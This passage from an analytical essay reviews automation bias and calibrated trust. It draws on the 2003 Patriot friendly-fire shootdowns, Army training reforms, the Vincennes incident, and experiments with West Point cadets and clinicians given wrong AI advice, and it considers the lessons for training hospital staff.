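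In 2003, Patriot was again used to stop ballistic missiles. Crews had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as one of these missiles. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to engage, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) They fired and destroyed the aircraft.

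Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, which was supposed to give people time for a second look. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which used its own seeker for the last part of its flight, had no missile to find and hit a US Navy F-18 that happened to be there. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

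The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more missiles came, but if they had, the Army's under-reliance on the system might have done as much harm as its earlier over-reliance. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

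American crews engaged 11 targets during the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the mistakes with the total number of coalition sorties, about 41,000. By that measure, Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,500. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, just as healthy patients far outnumber sick ones when a system issues alerts for a rare disease.

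### Why Hawley blamed the Army more than the crews

Hawley thought the Army's trust in Patriot was naive and that the system's success against the Scuds had encouraged this trust. In his 2007 report, he describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Yet operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The Army did not include this in operator training or tactics, so crews had no way to adjust their trust to the failures.

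He also thought the crews were badly prepared for their job. Over 25 years, the Army had automated more and more of Patriot, and operators had gone from controlling the system to watching it. Vane described the new job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the Army still taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills". Crews who were good at them believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

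The third problem Hawley identified was the system's design. Automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement as it unfolded. An operator with doubts could do little except stop the engagement, and had only seconds to do so. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

This fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F-18 shootdown. By the time of the second, commanders were already wary of Patriot and had added a safeguard. The tactical director didn't think he was ordering anyone to fire, so he wasn't accepting advice to fire. He misunderstood what the system would do when the launchers came back to ready. Someone whose trust in Patriot's classifications exactly matched their accuracy could have given the same order. Warning crews about excessive trust would not have helped much here,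 but drilling them on what each mode does might have, and so might a display that made the mode obvious.

The Defense Science Board also put more weight on causes outside the crew's control. It first cited the equipment that is supposed to identify friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals, which performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Second were weak communication links, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The operators' training to trust the software came third, grouped with the largely automatic way of working and the displays. In another incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy missile site, so identification was a problem even where Patriot's automation was not involved. With a failed identification signal and less than ten seconds to decide, even an ideal decision-maker might not have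 been able to tell that the Tornado was friendly.

### What accident investigations leave out

The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. But even a complete reconstruction of both shootdowns would not show how well the crews relied on Patriot in general.

Calculating an over-reliance rate would require knowing how often Patriot gave its crews wrong advice, but the public accounts include only the two times they accepted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles 200 times during the war and crews stopped 198 of the engagements. Their over-reliance rate would be 1%. If the software made the mistake only twice, the rate would be 100%. The accident record would be the same, even though the crews would be very good supervisors in the first case and hardly supervising at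 all in the second. The nine successful engagements can't be used to measure over-reliance either, because in automatic mode Patriot would have fired at those missiles whether the crew had judged the situation correctly or had not been looking.

Investigators also judge decisions already knowing the outcome. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough information to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias. His own view deserves some of the same caution. He had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and a member of the investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. A warning written 11 years before an accident is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but people who give such warnings tend to see the accident as proof that they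 were right.

To show that better training would have prevented an accident, researchers have to compare people who had the training with people who did not. The accident itself doesn't provide that comparison, but researchers have since run such experiments with cadets and soldiers.

### The laboratory's plan for better training

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set out what the Army should do instead. They based their advice on learning research, their observations of Patriot units and practice in other organisations, but did not test it on crews.

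They start with job analysis, which means working out what operators have to do, including the thinking, and breaking it down into parts a trainee can practise. They warn against updating an old task list, because the Army designed Patriot to fight aircraft, and a list from that period would miss much of what is difficult about supervising it against ballistic missiles. An air battle also has no fixed sequence of steps, and different sequences can work equally well, so trainers cannot simply check whether someone followed a set order.

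Trainees then need deliberate practice, which means working on chosen skills for a long time with an expert who corrects them. Hawley and colleagues contrast this with the "free play" they saw in many units, where crews worked through a scenario without close supervision. They cite an estimate that reaching an entry level of expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work. An American officer could qualify to run a Patriot control station after about eight months, and an enlisted operator after about nine. In Israel, an officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for the equivalent post. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

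The comparison suggests that the US Army was unusually quick to declare people ready, but it doesn't show how long training should take. Hawley and colleagues have no figures on whether the Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, and they say that neither organisation necessarily has the right answer.

Performance standards should cover the whole job. A trainee could pass a test on every individual task, they write, and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. They propose that crews work through benchmark scenarios of known difficulty and qualify only when they reach the standard, however long that takes.

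After each exercise, the trainer and crew go over what happened in an after-action review. The trainer has to explain why a decision was good or bad, not just replay it, because the review is meant to change how the crew thinks about the next case. If a crew correctly refuses to fire but does so for a poor reason, the trainer should point out the flaw in their reasoning.

The plan by Hawley and colleagues comes closest to calibrated trust where it deals with unreliable automation. They want operators to trust Patriot more in some situations than in others. To do that, operators must know how reliable it is, what causes its errors and which conditions make errors more likely. The developers therefore have to push the system until it fails, find the pattern in its failures and be "brutally honest" about it. This would give operators' trust what Lee and See call resolution. Hawley and colleagues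 cite one experiment that suggests people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them where the imperfections are. But they doubt that even well-prepared operators could always judge correctly when to trust Patriot, and they call for more research. They also cite some experiments that suggest failures have worse consequences when the automation is better, because long success makes people stop checking.

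Finally, Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, which is enough when things work as expected, from adaptive expertise, which people need when they don't. The Defense Science Board's classified 2004 report had recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", events they haven't been told to expect. Hawley's team agreed but thought this could easily go wrong. If trainers simply add a false missile track like the one in 2003, crews will learn to recognise that track and it will no longer surprise them. After about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and start to game it. The scenarios have to vary, and crews have to be allowed to fail in them, because people learn a lot from failure and much Army training was designed to avoid it.

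This seems to be the best idea in the plan and also the hardest to carry out. It requires expert instructors and a steady supply of new scenarios, and trainers can only create failures they can imagine. Hawley and colleagues also raise the possibility that people should first learn the job with less automation, because an automated system may hide the information a beginner would use to learn judgment.

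### How much the Army changed

In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared to test new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the unit completed its training events but that crews did not meet their performance goals. Hawley wrote in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. An Army assessment concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software.

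Bureaucracy also made faults in training harder to fix. When an Army test revealed one, the evaluators could tell the training commands, but the commands did not have to respond, whereas a manager responsible for faulty equipment had to produce a plan to fix it.

By 2017, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, had added oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Training scenarios included incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley found that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient, and that similar errors still happened in tests, especially when something unexpected happened. He and his colleagues had warned of roughly this in 2006.

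For an Army-sponsored study, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9. Not knowing which mode the system is in, the problem behind the F-18 shootdown, averaged 4.3. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, and most soldiers said that training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system in a firing decision.

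That may mean the training worked, but people who accept a machine's advice uncritically are unlikely to notice that they do. Specialist warrant officers were more worried about automation bias than the other groups, although the groups were too small to compare statistically. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that the bias often comes from ignorance, because an operator who does not know how a fault affects the display has no reason to doubt what it shows. They found that operator training still mostly covered procedures, and recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does. Part of the board of inquiry's criticism still applied sixteen years after the shootdowns. Neither Hawley nor Drzymala and colleagues give figures on whether crews now catch more of Patriot's errors.

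### The Navy's Aegis and the USS *Vincennes*

The US Navy uses a comparable system, Aegis, on its warships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Patriot and Aegis as a case study in how organisations shape automation bias. The technology is very similar, but the Army and the Navy approach it very differently. CSET concludes that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the use of a system, and that efforts to reduce this bias can succeed without preventing every mishap.

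Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis is useful for hospitals, because two hospitals can buy the same AI system and get different results. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference between the services is due to training, because their crews also worked in different settings. At the time of the shootdowns, a two-person crew in a van ran Patriot engagements, while an Aegis cruiser has a combat information centre. The Army later tested a Patriot command post built on a similar idea to that centre.

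The Navy had its own disaster on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. After more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that crews needed to practice adapting to ambiguous situations and to train as teams. Hawley went through two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of the *Vincennes*.

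People sometimes cite the *Vincennes* as the opposite of the Patriot cases, one in which the crew rejected correct data from Aegis. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he found the airliner was at 10,000 feet and climbing. In the first official account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said it was lower and diving.

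So the first official account was badly wrong. But the airliner's actual position doesn't establish what the crew's screens showed, and accounts of the screens differ. If the crew disregarded a clear and correct altitude reading, this was under-reliance. If the altitude was hard to read, or they misread it under stress, the lesson is more about display design. When the Pentagon released the findings, it planned both to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. That suggests officials saw problems with both the displays and the people. The *Vincennes* is therefore a shaky example of under-reliance, but a good example of how a crew can act on a false picture of events while using an advanced system.

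### How much of this applies to clinicians

Missile crews and clinicians do closely similar work in some ways. Both look for something rare among many harmless cases, so both will get false alarms, and both have to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

Most clinical AI only advises. When it flags something suspicious, it works like Patriot in semi-automatic mode, since nobody gets a biopsy until a doctor orders one. But an image reader that finds nothing is in practice closer to automatic mode, because the patient goes home unless the radiologist objects. If the system has missed something, Karraz and Shahin expect hospitals to overlook its part in the error.

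Time pressure is usually much lower in medicine. A radiologist who doubts a mark can look again, compare earlier scans or ask a colleague. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could do little of that in ten seconds, so their failure is more relevant to emergencies than to an ordinary reading session.

Patriot soldiers train full time on one system, and Hawley and colleagues still thought eight months was too short. A doctor may use an image reader, an early-warning alert and an LLM on the same day, and no hospital could spend months training her on each, so the 5,000-hour estimate can't guide training on any one tool. But she has already spent years learning to diagnose patients and can often check a system against her own examination. She mainly needs to learn where each system fails, which might take hours. This argument is weaker for trainees who have always worked with AI, because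 they may never have developed the judgement needed to check it.

Simulators let the Army show a crew any failure its trainers can think of, as often as they like. Hospitals can train clinicians in a similar way with stored scans, with the advantage that they can use the system's real misses, confirmed by later tests. Researchers have studied this kind of practice in experiments. It is harder to arrange for alerts, which depend on what is happening on a ward, and for LLMs, whose mistakes can change with the wording of a question.

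Hospitals also have far more cases. American Patriot crews had 11 engagements in a whole war, whereas a single radiologist may read thousands of films a year. A hospital could use those cases to measure where its system fails, which is what Hawley and colleagues wanted from Patriot's developers. But a radiologist may never hear about a nodule she missed, while the Army found out about both shootdowns and investigated them. For an after-action review to work in a hospital, someone would have to collect the later scans and biopsy results, match them with what the system had shown at the time and show them to the person who made the decision.

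## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, choose when the advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept or reject it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, whose graduates become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

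The cadets took part in May 2025 and the public in 2022. For both groups, the "AI" was a sentence on the screen rather than a working system, so the results show how people respond to being told that advice comes from an AI, not to any particular product.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the first five, participants could still see enough to work out the answer. The other five were harder, and sometimes one of the three features was completely hidden.

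After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". They also randomized whether the recommendation was right, so the advice was right only about half the time, and no more often when the adviser was described as well tested.

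Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give 14% and 23%, a discrepancy Kahn and colleagues do not explain, but on either set of figures cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. But cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched about equally often (11.7% and 11.4%).

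Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance and under-reliance only in the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

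### Why the percentages differ so much

The 3.9% and the 8.3% both describe how often cadets followed wrong advice, but they are shares of different totals. The 3.9% is 20 of the 516 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, right or wrong. It makes more sense to divide by the rounds with wrong advice, since cadets could follow wrong advice only in those. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about 258 of the 516 rounds should have had wrong advice, and 20 of 258 is 7.8%. The adjusted estimates are close to the figures calculated this way because they also come only from rounds with wrong advice.

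| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (assuming half) | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Adjusted estimate by Kahn and colleagues | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
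| As a share of rounds with right advice (assuming half) | 90% | 89% |

By either measure, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public. But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, and the adjusted estimate has an uncertainty range of 4.4% to 12.1%.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If half of the rounds had right advice, both groups "rejected" it about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it. A cadet who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch, but she seems to have counted as rejecting the advice. (RAIR leaves such cases out.)

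A rough correction is to count only the rounds in which correct advice could have fixed a mistake. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, they were already right in about 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice, which leaves 59 in which they could have corrected a mistake. They switched in about 29 of those and rejected the advice in the other 30, or about half. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right and, by the same calculation, rejected the advice in 304 of 382 such rounds, or about 80%.

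These estimates could be quite inaccurate, because time limits and hidden features probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. Still, they suggest that cadets may have been better than the public at both taking right advice and resisting wrong advice. The similarity between 44.4% and 45.1% is poor evidence against this, because only half of the advice was right, so neither figure could have gone much above 50%.

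Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. This finding probably still holds after the correction. But they acknowledge that a participant may keep an answer because she is confident in it, not because she distrusts the system. They could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer.

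### Whether training made the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' training, which now includes the basics of AI and its responsible use, but the study can't establish that training was the cause. West Point selects its cadets, so people weren't assigned to it at random, and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways. For example, 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample.

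The two groups were also studied three years apart, and ChatGPT and similar systems became everyday tools in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they say that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI undoubtedly comes from the newer tools. Young members of the public surveyed in 2025 might therefore have behaved more like the cadets.

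The difference in practice scores seems most important. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by switching to the advice, even when half of it is wrong. A cadet who is right three times in four has good reason to keep her answer. Because the advice was right only half the time, she would have done best to ignore it, though nobody had told her so.

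The difference between cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI. This is some evidence that something about West Point contributes to the difference. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for them probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

People's AI background did not predict how often they followed wrong advice once the regression accounted for whether they were cadets or members of the public. This may count against lessons about AI as the reason for the difference between the two groups. Trust didn't predict it either, and the groups' average trust scores were close (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1). Here too, a questionnaire about trust would have missed a large difference in behaviour.

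Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove training was the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training "could be effective", and that cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military. West Point could find out whether training was the cause by giving a course on AI to a random half of its cadets, testing everyone, and then teaching the other half.

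### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, and scored each person's AI background from their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

The researchers expected people with a little AI background to rely on AI most, because beginners often overestimate how much they understand. The results fit this. After AI advice, people with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Cadets scored higher on a similar index of AI background than the comparable public (0.41 against 0.25), which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that cadets are past the point where reliance peaks.

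The curve does not show that a short introduction to AI could make people worse at using it. It counts switches to right and wrong advice together, so a rate of 25% could be better or worse than 16%. The survey also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. Few people were at the expert end, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

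Another result from the survey comes closer to measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who scored below 60% during practice and switched answers when an AI disagreed with them. Among those with little AI background, about 50% of the switches corrected a mistake, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% corrected a mistake. Knowing about AI may help people who are weak at a task decide when to follow its advice, though the difference could have other causes, such as general ability.

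Skill at the task also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. People who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores switched 18% of the time. The low scorers paid little attention to how well tested the AI was. The perfect scorers switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues found the same pattern in cadets. Since these perfect scorers were members of the public with no West Point training, the cadets' attention to testing may come partly from being good at recognising aircraft.

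### Justified confidence

The US military calls its version of calibrated trust "justified confidence", meaning that a person's expectations of a system's accuracy match its real accuracy and rest on evidence such as test results or known error rates. Kahn and colleagues say that West Point tries to train cadets to have this confidence, and they see how cadets responded to information about a system's testing as a sign that this training works.

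The cadets behaved sensibly, since a well-tested system is usually more accurate than an unfinished one. In this experiment, though, the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate, so relying on it more could not improve their answers. The result shows that cadets adjust their reliance to what they are told about a system, but not that they can judge its accuracy, let alone recognise the cases where it is wrong.

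Justified confidence therefore depends heavily on the people who supply the information. If a hospital tells doctors that its image reader has passed extensive tests, they may reasonably rely on it more, but they will be misled if those tests used different scanners or healthier patients. By contrast, nobody told Patriot crews about known faults. A statement such as "this system misses one nodule in five on blurred films" would be more useful than a general assurance.

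### Soldiers who preferred human advice

People may treat AI advice differently when lives depend on it than when they are identifying drawings of aircraft. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested this with a close replica of an AI system that the military uses to recommend targets. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, such as civilian deaths. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

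*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

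An officer who approves fewer strikes when an AI recommends them may be turning down good recommendations or bad ones, so a preference for human advice doesn't necessarily mean under-reliance on AI. Similarly, when explanations closed the gap, people treated the two sources more alike but didn't necessarily make better decisions. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging, but more thought doesn't always lead to better choices.

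People may also behave differently in a war than in an experiment. A commenter on Schneier's blog contrasted the findings with reports that Israeli operators approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reporting of such hurried decisions was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, experiments on individuals would miss much of what matters, because an organisation can require people to follow a system they would otherwise question.

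AI hardly influenced Australian officer cadets in an experiment from August and September 2024. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Each cadet watched 12 films and decided whether to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels imitating those of an object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong.

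Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly, but what the stranger was carrying often did. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets relied on what they could see for themselves, and that a warning at the start that the labels could be wrong may have led some to ignore them. They could not test the second explanation because every group received the warning. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the labels. A label such as "rifle" only partly indicates whether someone intends to use the weapon, so the cadets may have lost little by ignoring the labels.

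### What trainers should measure

Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, and that each may need a separate remedy. Their figures for rejected advice are too weak to establish this, but there are good reasons to think it is true. The two errors happen in different cases, and anything that makes people reluctant to change their answers will help them keep right answers but also stop them from correcting wrong ones.

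Clinician A from the X-ray example shows how this can lower accuracy. She switched to the AI's answer 21 times when only the AI was right and 8 times when only she was right. Suppose a course full of stories about AI failures makes her half as willing to switch, and these numbers fall to about 11 and 4. She would give up half as many right answers, but she would also keep 19 mistakes that the AI could have corrected, up from 9. Her total would fall from 173 right answers to 167.

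This course would look like a success in an experiment that gave physicians only wrong advice. To detect the harm, trainers have to include cases where the system is right and the clinician is likely to be wrong, and record the clinician's answer before showing the advice. The advice also has to be right about as often as it would be in real use. If it is right only half the time, as at West Point, trainees who learn to ignore it may be responding correctly to the exercise but learning the wrong habit for a system that is right 95% of the time.

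## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Researchers have tested clinicians in much the same way as the West Point cadets were tested. They take medical cases with a known answer and attach advice that is wrong for some of them, so they know when following it is a mistake. Many write the advice themselves and tell participants that an AI produced it, as was done at West Point.

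### Wrong scores on mammograms

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers a 2023 experiment on mammograms the clearest estimate of automation bias so far. In that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

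| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America. Thomas Dratsch told the society that he had expected wrong suggestions to mislead the less experienced readers but was surprised by the effect on the most experienced.

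These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. If, for example, the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right alone, right advice added about 20 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 40. The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. It may also overstate how much experience protects against wrong advice, because some inexperienced radiologists would have misjudged the 12 mammograms without advice.

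Sánchez describes a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This supports Karraz and Shahin's argument that a missing alert can mislead as much as a wrong one. However, the study had few readers, and the researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

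### Doctors who could have learned from their patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 223 physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. They asked each physician to treat 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease, using a drug of unproven effectiveness. Labels attributed to an AI described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered, which is prompt feedback that hospitals rarely provide.

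The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. It worked in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
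| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and still believed the labels after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also thought an ineffective drug worked.

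Physicians may have kept trusting the label because the outcomes seemed to support it. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. The "high sensitivity" patients did better only because more of them got the drug. To see that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Trusting the label also left about 13 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, which meant about seven fewer recoveries among these fictional patients.

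In the second experiment, the average physician saw about 16 "high sensitivity" patients and 8 "low sensitivity" patients recover after taking the drug. The drug did nothing, but she could discover this only by noticing that untreated patients recovered just as often, and she had left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

Some physicians may have given very high ratings because they reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both groups. That would give a rating of about 70 even for a useless drug, but it doesn't explain why physicians rated the drug almost 20 points lower for the other group. Chance could also have misled some of them. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more for about a third of physicians. A physician who began by believing the label could reasonably have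 kept some of that belief, though chance differences would have contradicted the label as often as they supported it.

This result weakens the case that clinicians will learn when to trust a system just by using it. The labels were useless throughout and physicians saw every outcome immediately, so they didn't have to wait for a rare error to discover the problem. They still didn't learn, partly because their own decisions affected the evidence they saw. The same could easily happen on a ward. If doctors order fewer tests for patients an AI calls low-risk, they will find less disease among them whether or not the AI is right.

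Vinas and colleagues suggest that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and hadn't been told whether the AI had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. But Vinas and colleagues think the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have followed the evidence, which seems right.

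The experiments don't show that the physicians believed the labels because they came from an AI. No group saw the same labels from a human source. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers didn't attribute to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow its labels more closely.

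### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians in other experiments have tended to do the opposite. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists between June and September 2023. Each rated images of 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw a rating from a supposed AI and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong for 5 of the 24 lesions.

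The dermatologists were right 64% of the time alone and 65% with the AI, and would have been right 79% of the time if they had always followed it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they ended up right in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 86%.

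The high RSR mostly reflects a reluctance to change any answer, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. The dermatologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14% of the cases where they could, more often than they corrected a mistake. Their sensitivity, by the signal-detection measure described earlier, was about −0.2, slightly worse than if they had switched at random.

The scoring explains some of this. Küper and colleagues counted marks from 41 to 60 as wrong for every lesion. Suppose a dermatologist puts a malignant lesion at 10, sees that the AI puts it at 80, and moves her mark to 45. She has moved halfway towards the right advice but is counted as rejecting it. Another who moves a benign lesion from 38 to 42 is counted as misled. On average, the dermatologists moved somewhat further towards right advice than wrong advice, so they could tell them apart to some extent.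 But they moved only about a tenth of the way in either case, so the scoring doesn't explain all of their reluctance.

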